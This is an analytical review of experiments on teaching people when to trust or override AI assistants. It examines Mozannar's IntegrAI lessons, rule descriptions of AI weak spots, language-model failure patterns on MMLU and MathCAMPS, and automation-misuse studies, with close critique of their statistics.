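The greedy group scored about the same overall as the untaught group, with a margin of error of 3.4 points on each score. In the World Economic Forum's *Can you trust your AI assistant?*, Mozannar concludes from this that taught people could "simulate the AI's answer as well as if they had seen it". Similar scores don't show that, because the groups could have reached them in different ways. To separate the effect of teaching from the effect of seeing the AI's answer, the experiment would have needed an untaught group that couldn't see it and a taught group that could. That taught group would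 also be closer to real use, since most aids show their advice.

Teaching did not make people much better at choosing when to defer. The AI was right on 7 of 15 questions, so people who deferred at random would have scored about 47% on the questions they left to it. The greedy group scored 50.7%. The figures in the table imply that this group deferred on about 60% of the questions the AI got right and 51% of those it got wrong. The untaught group deferred on about 61% and 39%, so the taught group overrelied on the AI more.

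The difference in screens probably explains part of this, because people who can see the AI's answer can reject one that looks implausible. Mozannar and colleagues add that people may press the button to save typing when they already agree with the AI.

The greedy group scored 10 points higher than the untaught group on the questions they answered themselves. Mozannar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the greedy group better recognized which questions they could answer better than the AI. But if the untaught group used the button for questions on which they agreed with the AI, the questions they answered themselves were probably harder. Practice could also have helped the greedy group, although the LIME group practised too and scored only 56.9 on the questions they answered themselves.

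### Did learning the lesson cause the higher scores?

In the greedy group, 25 of 50 people wrote accurate rules, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants," compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. The researchers judged the rules without seeing anyone's test score, so this is good evidence that the full method teaches the lessons better than LIME. The comparison can't show whether the choice of examples or the contrasting cases made the difference.

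People in the greedy group who missed the lesson often wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic. Because half the group missed it, Mozannar and colleagues later had an algorithm write the rules.

The 25 people who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, against 53.5 for the other 25. Mozannar told the World Economic Forum, "When teaching is successful, it has a significant impact." But people were not randomly assigned to these two groups, and careful readers are more likely both to write an accurate rule and to answer questions about a passage correctly, whether or not the rule helps them.

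The detailed scores fit this explanation better. Accurate learners did much better on the questions they answered themselves, scoring 73.9 against 60.6. On the questions they left to the AI, they scored 53.4 against 50.0, well within the margin of error. If they had done better because they knew where the AI fails, they should have been much better at deferring. Their own answers account for about 6 of the 9 points between the two halves, and better deferring accounts for about 2. In the LIME group, people with accurate rules also did much better on their own answers, at 70.0 against 53.7, and no better on the questions they left to the AI.

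Knowing the AI's weak topics doesn't make anyone better at reading a passage. It could have helped indirectly if the rules had led people to answer the questions they found easy themselves. But the researchers chose the weak topics at random, so there is no particular reason to expect people to find those topics easier.

The untaught group scored 57.6. In the greedy group, people with accurate rules scored 5 points higher than that, and the rest scored 4 points lower. If teaching caused the 5-point gain, it may also have caused the 4-point loss. The more natural explanation is that the people who missed the lesson were weaker at the task to begin with, in which case those who learned it were probably stronger.

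Even with their rules on the screen, people whose rules were accurate deferred to the AI on about 47% of the questions it got wrong. Two of the 11 topics had no teaching example, but that can explain only part of the problem. Mozannar says people didn't always follow their own rules, and the researchers don't know why. One possible reason is that a person who can't answer a question loses nothing by letting the AI answer it, even on a topic where the AI is usually wrong.

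### Real errors are less tidy

The simulated AI made the lessons about as easy as they could be, because a single example revealed how it did on a whole topic. Mozannar and colleagues had first examined a real model that was among the best on these questions, and found only a few small regions of error, with no topic standing out. The model scored clearly lower on one cluster of questions, but the researchers could see no theme in it to teach. Newer models can be just as hard to summarise. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) grouped one set of maths problems by school skill. For GPT-4o, they found only one group worth teaching, and it covered 11.2% of the model's errors.

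Even in its weak regions, a real AI is usually right on many cases. The X-ray aid described earlier was right on 60% of children's images and 95% of adults'. A single random example from the children's images would probably show it succeeding. Three random children's images would include at least one error 78% of the time, but three random adult images would also include one 14% of the time. A course would therefore need several examples for each region, and nine examples would cover only a few regions.

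A teacher could choose an error that makes the weakness obvious, but the doctor might then conclude that the aid always fails on children's images and ignore it there, even if it reads them more accurately than she does.

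## How are rules about when to trust an AI learned from data and taught?

A written rule can state how often the AI fails on a kind of case, which a single example can't do. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested such rules in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They gave each of 225 online workers one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images into ten types of scene, or telling apart ten species of bird. Within each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers along with short statements such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Each statement appeared next to the cases it applied to, so people didn't have to remember it.

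The researchers made up the AI's answers and chose its weaknesses. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 3 of the 10 from two weak regions. In the bird task, for instance, it usually confused red-bellied woodpeckers with red-headed ones. Participants read that the AI was 90% accurate, but it would reach 90% only if about 8% of its cases came from the weak regions. In the experiment a third did, so the statements had about four times as many chances to help as they would have had at 8%.

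People who saw the statements were significantly better than people working alone at spotting fake reviews and identifying birds. But the overall difference between them and people who saw only the AI's answers, which isolates the effect of the statements, was not significant in any task. In the satellite task, people were already about 90% accurate without help, and neither the AI nor the statements significantly improved on that.

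The statements helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people working alone, and the statement about the AI's confusion prevented this. With fake reviews, the statements made no detectable difference in the weak regions, although they could have helped a lot. When there are only two possible answers and the AI is right 20% of the time, a person who always gives the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. They recommend simple statements that people can act on and that cover only common or serious failures.

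Developers might prefer to fix a weakness they find, but fixing one failure in a neural network can cause others. Warning users is a reasonable stopgap, but with a real AI, someone first has to find the regions where it performs poorly.

### The data behind the rules

In their 2023 paper, Mozannar and colleagues automated both the search for regions and the writing of the rules, with a method called IntegrAI. For each past case, IntegrAI needs four things:

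- the correct answer
- the answer a person gives without the AI
- the AI's answer
- whether people relied on the AI when they could see its answer

The last item records people's habits, so that the algorithm doesn't spend lessons on cases where people already use the AI well.

Data about people is expensive to collect. For the traffic-light task, 25 people judged blurred road photographs, first alone and then with the AI. Pressing a button marked "Use AI Answer" counted as relying on it. The researchers used the resulting records of people's own answers and their reliance on the AI, which covered 400 images, to train models that predicted what people would do on the rest of a set of about 7,000. About 94% of the human data behind the rules was therefore predicted. The researchers adjusted the models so that the predicted answers were right as often as people's real ones, but a model can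 match people's average accuracy and still predict mistakes on the wrong images.

The rules also reflect the habits of those 25 people, which may differ from those of the person taking the course. If the developer updates the AI, the answers people gave without its help are still usable, but people may rely on the new version differently, so the data on reliance would need to be collected again.

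### What a region is

Like the researchers' 2021 method, IntegrAI turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The numbers work like coordinates, so similar cases lie close together. For photographs, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that places images and written descriptions in the same space, so a computer can measure how well a sentence fits an image.

The AI's answer is also one of the coordinates, so a region could consist of dark street scenes in which the AI reports no traffic light. Such a region is more useful than the rows on the human-AI card that grouped images by how many lights they actually contained, because the user can see what the AI reported.

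Each region has a centre, a radius and a set of weights. A case belongs to the region if

‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ

where e is the case's embedding, a is the AI's answer, c is the centre and γ is the radius. The weights w multiply the differences between the case and the centre, one coordinate at a time, before the formula combines them into a distance.

Suppose a region has a radius of 2, and a photograph differs from its centre by 3 on one coordinate and by 1 on another. If both weights are 1, the photograph's distance from the centre is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, so it is outside the region. Reducing the first weight to 0.1 shrinks the distance to √(0.3² + 1²), or about 1.04, which puts it inside. The weights let the algorithm ignore differences that don't affect whether people should use the AI, which might include the weather or the colour of the cars.

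### How much a rule would help

Like the 2021 algorithm, IntegrAI judges a possible lesson by how many errors it would remove. This is its gain:

G = Σ [loss under the person's habit − loss under the rule]

The sum runs over every case in the region, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Here is an invented region of 40 cases:

| What people do in the region | Errors | Gain |
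|---|---|---|
| Follow their habit | 12 | – |
| Always use the AI | 6 | 6 |
| Always ignore the AI | 15 | −3 |

Always using the AI removes 12 − 6 = 6 errors, so the rule for this region is "use the AI".

The gain counts errors, so it favours large regions. A rule that removes 6 errors from a region of 40 cases scores higher than one that removes all 5 errors from a region of 10. Without a size limit, the algorithm might choose regions so large that their rules amounted to "use the AI on most things". In one set of simulations, the researchers therefore aimed for regions that each covered between 1% and 20% of the cases.

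They also set a target for consistency, the share of cases with the same best action, which was 80% in those simulations. This is stricter than it looks, because their formula treats using the AI as the best action only when the AI is right and the person alone is wrong. If both are right or both are wrong, ignoring the AI counts as the best action. In the invented region, people working alone make 15 errors, so at most 15 of the 40 cases can count towards "use the AI", and a useful rule would fall far short of the 32 needed to reach 80%. However, the search penalises regions that miss the targets but does not exclude them, and in another set of simulations the researchers dropped the consistency target altogether.

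### Adding regions one at a time

The algorithm starts from people's existing habits and repeats the following steps:

1. It tries several starting centres, spread across the data.
2. From the most promising one, it gradually adjusts the centre, radius and weights to increase the gain. It does this once for "use the AI" and once for "ignore the AI".
3. It keeps whichever rule has the larger gain, provided that the gain reaches a set minimum.
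4. It works out which errors would remain if people followed all the rules so far, and looks for the next region.

A case is either inside a region or outside it, so a tiny change in the radius usually changes nothing and doesn't show the algorithm which way to adjust it. During the search in step 2, IntegrAI therefore lets cases near the boundary belong partly to the region.

Step 4 stops the algorithm from teaching the same correction twice. As in the 2021 method, a vote among the regions settles cases where they overlap, and the person follows their usual habit in cases outside every region.

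Mozannar and colleagues compared IntegrAI with their own 2021 algorithm and with DOMINO, an earlier method that looks for regions where an AI makes errors. They simulated people who followed ten rules perfectly. On the road photographs, the error rate was 17.8% with IntegrAI's rules and 18.9% with the rules from each of the other methods. On a sentence-sentiment task, IntegrAI did no better than the other two.

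They also planted regions in simulated data to see whether the algorithm could find them. On the road photographs, IntegrAI scored 0.02 for recovering them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A computer can still benefit somewhat from rules with odd boundaries because it can check whether a case falls inside them, but a person has to recognise the region by looking, which is much harder if the region doesn't match any real pattern.

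### Putting a region into words

Each region is a list of numbers, so IntegrAI uses a language model to describe it in words. The model receives only captions of the images, from 15 random cases inside the region and 5 outside it. It writes a short description that should fit the first set and exclude the second. The algorithm then looks for two counterexamples: the case outside the region that best fits the description and the case inside it that fits worst. It adds their captions to the two sets and prompts the model for a new description, and can repeat this several times.

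One region contained photographs of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the absence of cars, because captions list only what is in a picture. The search for counterexamples then found a photograph from outside the region, of a city street at night full of cars. After two rounds, the description became "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

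In a test on photographs that all contained one kind of object, showing the language model cases from outside the region changed its description of the apple photographs from "fruit" to "apple", but the improvement across 73 kinds of object was small. Descriptions scored 65 out of 100 for similarity to the right word without outside cases, 67 with them and 68 after ten rounds of counterexamples, each with a standard error of about 3 points.

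The descriptions used in the real traffic-light course were much worse than the highway example. One of the ten read "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Seven of the ten mentioned traffic lights, although the person's task was to decide whether a photograph contained one. The researchers had used earlier instructions for the language model that worked slightly worse. A deeper problem is that IntegrAI chooses its regions before trying to describe them, so it can settle on one that has no simple description. The researchers suggest searching for regions and descriptions together.

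### What happens in a lesson

People first practise the task without the AI and read the human-AI card. They then take one lesson per region:

1. They judge a case from the region. They can see the AI's answer and can choose to use it.
2. They find out whether they were right and whether the AI was.
3. They learn that the case belongs to a larger region. They read its description and the rule, see how accurate people and the AI are on it, and can browse more of its cases.

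After the last lesson, they repeat every lesson in which they answered wrongly.

The case in step 1 is chosen at random from those where the rule gives the best action, so it never contradicts the rule. The accuracy figures in step 3 show that the region has exceptions.

### Did the lessons work?

Mozannar and colleagues tested the course on traffic lights and on multiple-choice exam questions. The exam questions came from 14 subjects in MMLU, a standard test for language models. The AI for these questions was GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. The traffic-light course had ten regions and the exam course had seven. Each group had about 50 people recruited online, who judged 20 images or answered 15 questions in each condition.

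Some groups also saw live recommendations. When a test case fell inside a learned region, the screen showed the region's description and the advice to use or ignore the AI. These are the shares of correct answers:

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
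| Lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Lessons with DOMINO's regions | 80.4% | Not tested |

On traffic lights, people who took the lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than people who used the AI without them. This was the only significant improvement over that group (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). The standard errors imply that the true gain could plausibly be between about 2 and 9 points. Everyone had read the human-AI card, so this gain is in addition to any effect of the card.

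It's less clear that the gain came from IntegrAI's rules. The group taught with DOMINO's regions scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. The researchers take this as a sign that the improvement didn't come just from getting used to the task. But a significant effect for one course and not the other isn't enough to show that the courses differ, and the researchers report no direct test between them. The gap is 2.2 points, with a margin of error of nearly 4. The DOMINO lessons also left out step 3, so people never saw a written rule or browsed the region. Even if the gap were real, it could be due to the missing step rather than the algorithm that found the regions.

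Practice could explain part of the improvement. People who took the lessons judged at least ten more blurred photographs, learned the right answer each time and repeated the ones they got wrong, which may have made them better at spotting blurred traffic lights. In the test, they took 5.9 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 for the group without lessons. The DOMINO group also had practice, and it scored 3.2 points higher than the group without lessons.

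In the simulations, a person who was right 80% of the time improved to only 82.2% by following ten rules perfectly. The real participants beat people working alone by 4.1 points, even though they were trying to follow vague rules from memory. The simulated person made mistakes at random, so rules may help more when people's mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of cases. But the researchers didn't test people without the AI after their lessons, which would have shown directly how much better they had become at spotting traffic lights themselves.

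The results also don't include overreliance or underreliance rates. People who took the lessons pressed "Use AI Answer" on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% without lessons. They were told to press it only if the AI had helped them, so these percentages leave out cases where someone reached the same answer on their own. The figures don't show whether the extra presses came on images where the AI was right.

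### Why the exam questions came out differently

On the exam questions, accuracy was 0.6 points lower with the lessons, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The data are therefore consistent with a modest benefit, a modest harm or no effect.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people needed lessons less because GPT-3.5's explanations often revealed that it was unsure, sometimes by saying that a question lacked the information needed to answer it. They also point to the 20-point gap between people and the AI, which leaves fewer questions on which a person should overrule it. Stringham and colleagues later proposed two other explanations: inaccurate descriptions of the AI's failures and the use of team accuracy as the measure.

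The exam rules were clearer than the traffic-light rules, and several matched recognisable subjects, such as sociology, or psychology and neuroscience. Yet the traffic-light course worked better, which suggests that clear rules were not what mattered most. Practice may explain much of the traffic-light result, because a person can get better at seeing blurred lights in a few minutes but can't learn sociology from one question. This is only a guess, since the two studies differed in many other ways.

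### Teaching in advance or advising on the spot

Live recommendations showed no advantage over lessons in these studies, even though the computer works out which region a case belongs to, so the user doesn't have to remember ten descriptions or decide which one fits.

On traffic lights, people who got only the recommendations scored 81.4%, compared with 82.6% for lessons, a difference too small to show which worked better. Adding recommendations after the lessons seemed to lower accuracy. The same people took the test with and without recommendations, in random order, and scored 2.7 points lower with them. They pressed "Use AI Answer" on 66.5% of images with the recommendations and 25.5% without them. The researchers don't report a direct test of the accuracy difference, but such a large increase in use of the AI clearly didn't improve accuracy.

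On the exam questions, people who got only the recommendations scored 5.2 points lower than people who used the AI with no extra help, and took about 6 seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy is suggestive at most (corrected p = 0.101). MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that recommendations without training made people perform worse, but this fits only the exam questions. On the traffic light task, people who got only the recommendations scored 4.2 points higher than those with no extra help, though that difference wasn't significant either.

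Mozannar told MIT News that people given only recommendations seem to get confused, and that they don't like being told what to do. He added that wrong recommendations could do harm. The rules came from average human performance, so a rule that is right for most people could be wrong for a weaker user.

The statements in the Cabrera experiment were also shown live, and they prevented mistakes on the woodpeckers. But they were accurate by design, and each one described a specific failure. They also gave the AI's error rate and left the decision to people, while IntegrAI's recommendations were instructions with a vague description as the reason. A worthwhile experiment would test whether IntegrAI's recommendations work better when they show accuracy figures instead of instructions.

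A more recent study, *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), also supports combining the two approaches. It divided 60 people into three groups before a fast-paced surveillance task with an AI partner. One group read documentation about the AI, another practised with it, and the third got no preparation. Both prepared groups developed sophisticated strategies sooner than the unprepared one. The AI's strengths and weaknesses relative to the person's own, a comparison IntegrAI tries to teach, were among the most useful things to know. The documentation group adopted these strategies fastest, but it also became too cautious to reach high scores. Bowers and colleagues recommend documentation followed by structured practice and free exploration.

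*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recommends showing people where the AI has succeeded and failed in each subject as they work with it, rather than only giving them a fixed summary beforehand. This record would stay current if the AI or the mix of cases changed, but someone would have to find out the correct answers. The recommendation comes from a question-answering study in which people worked with two AIs. People alone were right on just over a third of the questions, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AIs' answers. A running record would mainly help such people choose which AI to follow.

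## Does teaching people a language model's weak spots help?

People can learn some of a language model's weak spots, but it isn't clear that this improves their decisions. Users may be even less reliable than the model in those areas, and a better model's weak spots are fewer and harder to describe.

Much of the evidence comes from attempts to explain why the exam-question course about GPT-3.5 didn't make people more accurate. Stringham and colleagues considered whether GPT-3.5's errors were too scattered to teach, whether IntegrAI described them badly, and whether team accuracy was the wrong measure of what people learned.

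### Do the errors form patterns?

A failure pattern is worth teaching only if it accounts for a good share of the model's errors and the model fails on it often. Stringham and colleagues measure this with two numbers:

- Coverage is the number of errors in the group divided by all the errors the model makes.
- The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right answers in it.

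Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test, and one group of questions contains 20 of those errors and 40 right answers. The group's coverage is 20/100 = 0.20, and its error ratio is 20/40 = 0.5. An error ratio of 0.5 means the model is wrong on one question in three in that group, not one in two.

Neither number is enough alone. A group called "complex problem solving" might contain most of the errors only because it contains most of the test questions. If a group has just three questions and the model answers all of them wrongly, its error ratio is infinite, but the group is too small to be worth memorising.

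To see whether such groups exist, the researchers used labels that people had already given to the questions. MMLU, the source of the exam questions, labels them by subject. MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 maths problems, labels them by 49 school standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. The researchers counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5:

| Questions | Model | Groups worth teaching | Share of the model's errors |
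|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 37.6% |
| MMLU, health | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.7% |
| MMLU, maths | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 100% |

Three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 had between four and seven such groups on MathCAMPS, so a lack of patterns doesn't explain why the exam course failed. The last row is less useful, though, because every maths subject passed the cutoff. The only lesson is that GPT-3.5 was bad at maths.

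The researchers also left out one MathCAMPS standard with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the analysis. That was right if the failures came from a fault in the marking, but if they were real, this was the standard most worth teaching users about.

### Can software find the patterns?

Many sets of questions have no such labels, so a developer needs another way to find the patterns. Stringham and colleagues compared four methods. In direct prompting, they gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. D5 also uses the questions the model got right and looks for differences between the two sets. The other two methods, IntegrAI and Mapper graphs, group similar questions before a language model describes each group.

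Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. For each known pattern, only the best-matching description counted. These are the averages:

| Model and questions | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
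| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU maths | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The researchers judged that a description scoring 4 usually has enough detail to teach, while one scoring 3 often omits something important and can mislead. GPT-3.5, for example, was weak at multiplying and dividing fractions. A description that scored 2 warned about fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", which would have made users distrust the model on the wrong problems.

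Direct prompting was best or tied for best in six of the seven rows, but it scored above 4 only on MMLU maths. That was the easiest test because every maths subject was a failure pattern, so a method couldn't name a wrong one. On the same problems, the score was lower for GPT-4o, which had one pattern to find, than for GPT-3.5, which had five.

The scoring was also generous because it didn't penalize methods for describing weaknesses that didn't exist, although users would waste effort on them. The researchers also told D5 and IntegrAI how many patterns to look for, which a developer wouldn't know.

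Stringham and colleagues suggest that IntegrAI's poor descriptions may explain why the exam course failed. In that course, however, IntegrAI could use each question's subject name, which would have revealed the answer in this comparison. Several of its descriptions in the course named a subject, so poor wording is at most part of the explanation.

### When "avoid the model here" is bad advice

A guideline such as "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable" assumes that the user can do better without it. In the group with 20 wrong answers and 40 right ones, the model is right two-thirds of the time. A person who is right half the time would get 30 of those 60 questions right on her own, so she would get 10 fewer right by avoiding the model. A person who is right 80% of the time would get 48 right, 8 more than the model.

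In general, a model with error ratio r is right on 1/(1 + r) of the questions in the group. A person who is right on a share h of them should avoid the model only if

h > 1/(1 + r), or equivalently r > (1 − h)/h

The last fraction is the person's own error ratio. She should therefore avoid the model only where its error ratio is higher than hers, so the cutoff depends on the person. It is 1 for someone who is right half the time and 0.11 for an expert who is right 90% of the time.

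People working alone got 52.8% of the exam questions right, against 72.9% for GPT-3.5. The human-AI card that Mozannar and colleagues showed participants gave GPT-3.5's accuracy on its five weakest subjects, and all five pass the 0.5 cutoff. The last column below assumes that a person is right 52.8% of the time in every subject:

| Subject | GPT-3.5's accuracy | Error ratio | Change in accuracy from avoiding GPT-3.5 |
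|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 42% | 1.38 | +10.8 points |
| Machine learning | 43% | 1.33 | +9.8 points |
| Moral scenarios | 44% | 1.27 | +8.8 points |
| High school statistics | 59% | 0.69 | −6.2 points |
| Elementary maths | 60% | 0.67 | −7.2 points |

The exam questions covered 14 subjects in roughly equal numbers. Someone who otherwise always followed GPT-3.5 would therefore gain only about 1 point on the whole exam by avoiding it on all five subjects, and about 2 points by avoiding it on the first three. The comparison between people with and without lessons had a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so it would probably not have detected a gain this small even if everyone had followed the rules perfectly.

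Real people aren't equally good at every subject, so the possible gain could be larger. Many participants would have been guessing on the machine learning questions. Each moral question describes two short scenarios and asks in which of them the main character does something clearly wrong. Most people can probably answer these. A person who got 90% of them right would gain over 3 points on the whole exam by ignoring GPT-3.5 on that subject alone.

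IntegrAI's lessons compared people's accuracy with the model's, which a list of failure patterns does not do. The marketing lesson, for instance, told people to rely on GPT-3.5 because it was right 92% of the time and people were right only 40% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as depending on how accurate people think the model is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake. Knowing the failure patterns helps people with only the first of these judgments.

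Failure patterns make more sense as advice about what to check. In the group of 60, a person with a calculator or a good reference book would find one error for every three answers she checked. If the model were right 95% of the time, she would find one in every 20. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the effort it takes and the harm an error would do, so a hospital might reasonably choose a much lower cutoff than 0.5.

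### Can people learn to predict the failures?

Someone may know that a model is likely to fail on a question and still be unable to answer it herself, so what she learned about the model would not improve team accuracy. Stringham and colleagues therefore propose testing whether people can anticipate the model's failures.

The researchers first tried this with online workers but trusted only two of six responses after two rounds of instructions. They then recruited 20 people from their own network, doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each of 20 exam questions, participants chose to use the AI, not to use it, or to answer "uncertain". They then learned IntegrAI's original descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and answered the same questions again. Scores rose for 18 of the 20 people (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations, which is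 conventionally a large effect.

This result is hard to interpret because of how the test was scored. According to a caption to one of the test screens, the correct choice was the one "based on the onboarding", not on whether GPT-3.5 had answered the question correctly. The results for five questions that matched none of the descriptions support this reading. The correct choice for them was apparently "uncertain", which makes sense only if choices were scored against the lessons, since GPT-3.5 must have been either right or wrong on each question.

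Before the lessons, people scored zero on those five questions because they had no way of knowing that "uncertain" was the expected choice. Afterward they scored 63%. Since these were a quarter of the questions, the rise added about 16 points to the total score. The average gain was 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for people with it, so these five questions could account for most or all of the improvement.

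The study also had no group that answered twice without the lessons, and people had already seen the questions the second time. The new measure was meant to separate knowledge of the model from the user's own ability, but the question people were asked did not do this. For example, a person who expects GPT-3.5 to be right 43% of the time on machine learning, and herself to be right 25% of the time, should choose to use it. A better test would ask people whether the model's answer is right, use new questions, and score people against what the model did.

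The results varied by subject. On global facts, which the descriptions covered, scores rose from 13% to 87%. On moral scenarios, which they didn't mention, scores fell from 64% to 12%. People had predicted failure on 16 of the moral scenarios questions before the lessons, but on only 3 afterward. The researchers suggest that people had applied a lesson about sociology, where GPT-3.5 does well. The lessons made people more confident in the model on one of its worst subjects, where they probably could have done better themselves.

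### How people generalise from what they see

People make similar mistakes without any lessons. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then let them change their estimate after seeing how the model had answered a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. In one case, people who saw Meta's Llama 2 correctly answer a question about Hume's theory of morality became more confident that it could tell which of two simple acts was wrong, but it couldn't.

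For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A model trained on the judgments predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A lesson with one success and one failure may therefore leave people with a worse impression of the language model than a balanced account would.

Vafa and colleagues also found that if people would use a model only when at least 99% confident in it, their expectations matched GPT-4 less well than any of the other seven models tested. But GPT-4 scored 0.379, against 0.392 for the best model, and the researchers report no margins of error. At that cutoff, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong. The scores imply that after seeing one answer, people would give every model a roughly 60% chance of getting those questions right, and this shared overconfidence matters more than the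 ranking.

One cause is that people expect the problems they find hard to be hard for a model too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school maths problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but its errors were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do better on problems that were easy for people. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

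Feedback didn't fully correct this belief. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had people choose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and showed them whether each answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of people chose this policy at the end, and 34% used the AI for everything. When the screen presented the AI as a "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a plainer presentation is easy for a designer to try.

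The same habit can make people reject a good model. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. Some were near misses, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were equally useless but further from the question. Afterward, 49% of parents who saw the near misses chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the more distant answers. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so a teacher who chooses bizarre errors because they are memorable may discourage people from using a model they should use.

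People also expect a model's choices to resemble human ones. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) compared people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices with its actual choices. Their average predictions were much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's.

### What stronger models leave to teach

All the models in these experiments came out in 2024 or earlier. The number of MathCAMPS groups worth teaching fell from five for GPT-3.5 to one for GPT-4o, so at least four of the five lessons about GPT-3.5 would have been out of date for GPT-4o. People who had learned those lessons might have avoided using GPT-4o on problems it usually solved.

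The remaining lesson could improve accuracy only slightly. The MathCAMPS standards average 100 problems each, so one standard makes up about 2% of the problems. Even if GPT-4o had failed every problem in its weak group and the user could solve them all, not using it for that group would raise their overall accuracy by only about 2 points. The group contains 11.2% of GPT-4o's errors, so almost nine in ten fall outside the lesson.

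*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that high average quality isn't enough if people can't tell where the model is reliable. But finding a model's weak spots takes more questions with known answers as errors become rarer. Collecting 100 errors takes about 2,000 such questions if the model is right 95% of the time, and 10,000 if it is right 99% of the time. A developer could find more weak spots by lowering the error rate at which a group of questions counts as one, but the model would then be right on most questions in each group, and often more accurate than the user. Weak spots like these are useful mainly for deciding which answers to check.

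People using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, may need to learn how to give instructions rather than which subjects the agent is weak in. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users had few clear cues from the systems, so they used the results to work out what to expect. Some thought they should give the agent one step at a time, but it treated the first step as the whole task. A list of weak subjects wouldn't have told them how much of the task to include in the first instruction.

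## Does meeting the AI's errors in training work better than being warned?

People who have seen an aid fail check it more than people who have only been told that it can fail. But they become more careful only about the kind of failure they saw, and some check the aid and still follow its wrong advice. Seeing errors can also backfire when people can't check the advice, because they can only respond by following it less often.

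Most of the evidence comes from research on industrial automation. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning users that an aid can fail with letting them experience its failures. In the study, 23 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system that controlled the cabin's air automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. Students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and vanished after 10 seconds. They also had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

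The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults without the aid. In a second session they practised with it, and the researchers told them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and an experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults.

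The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

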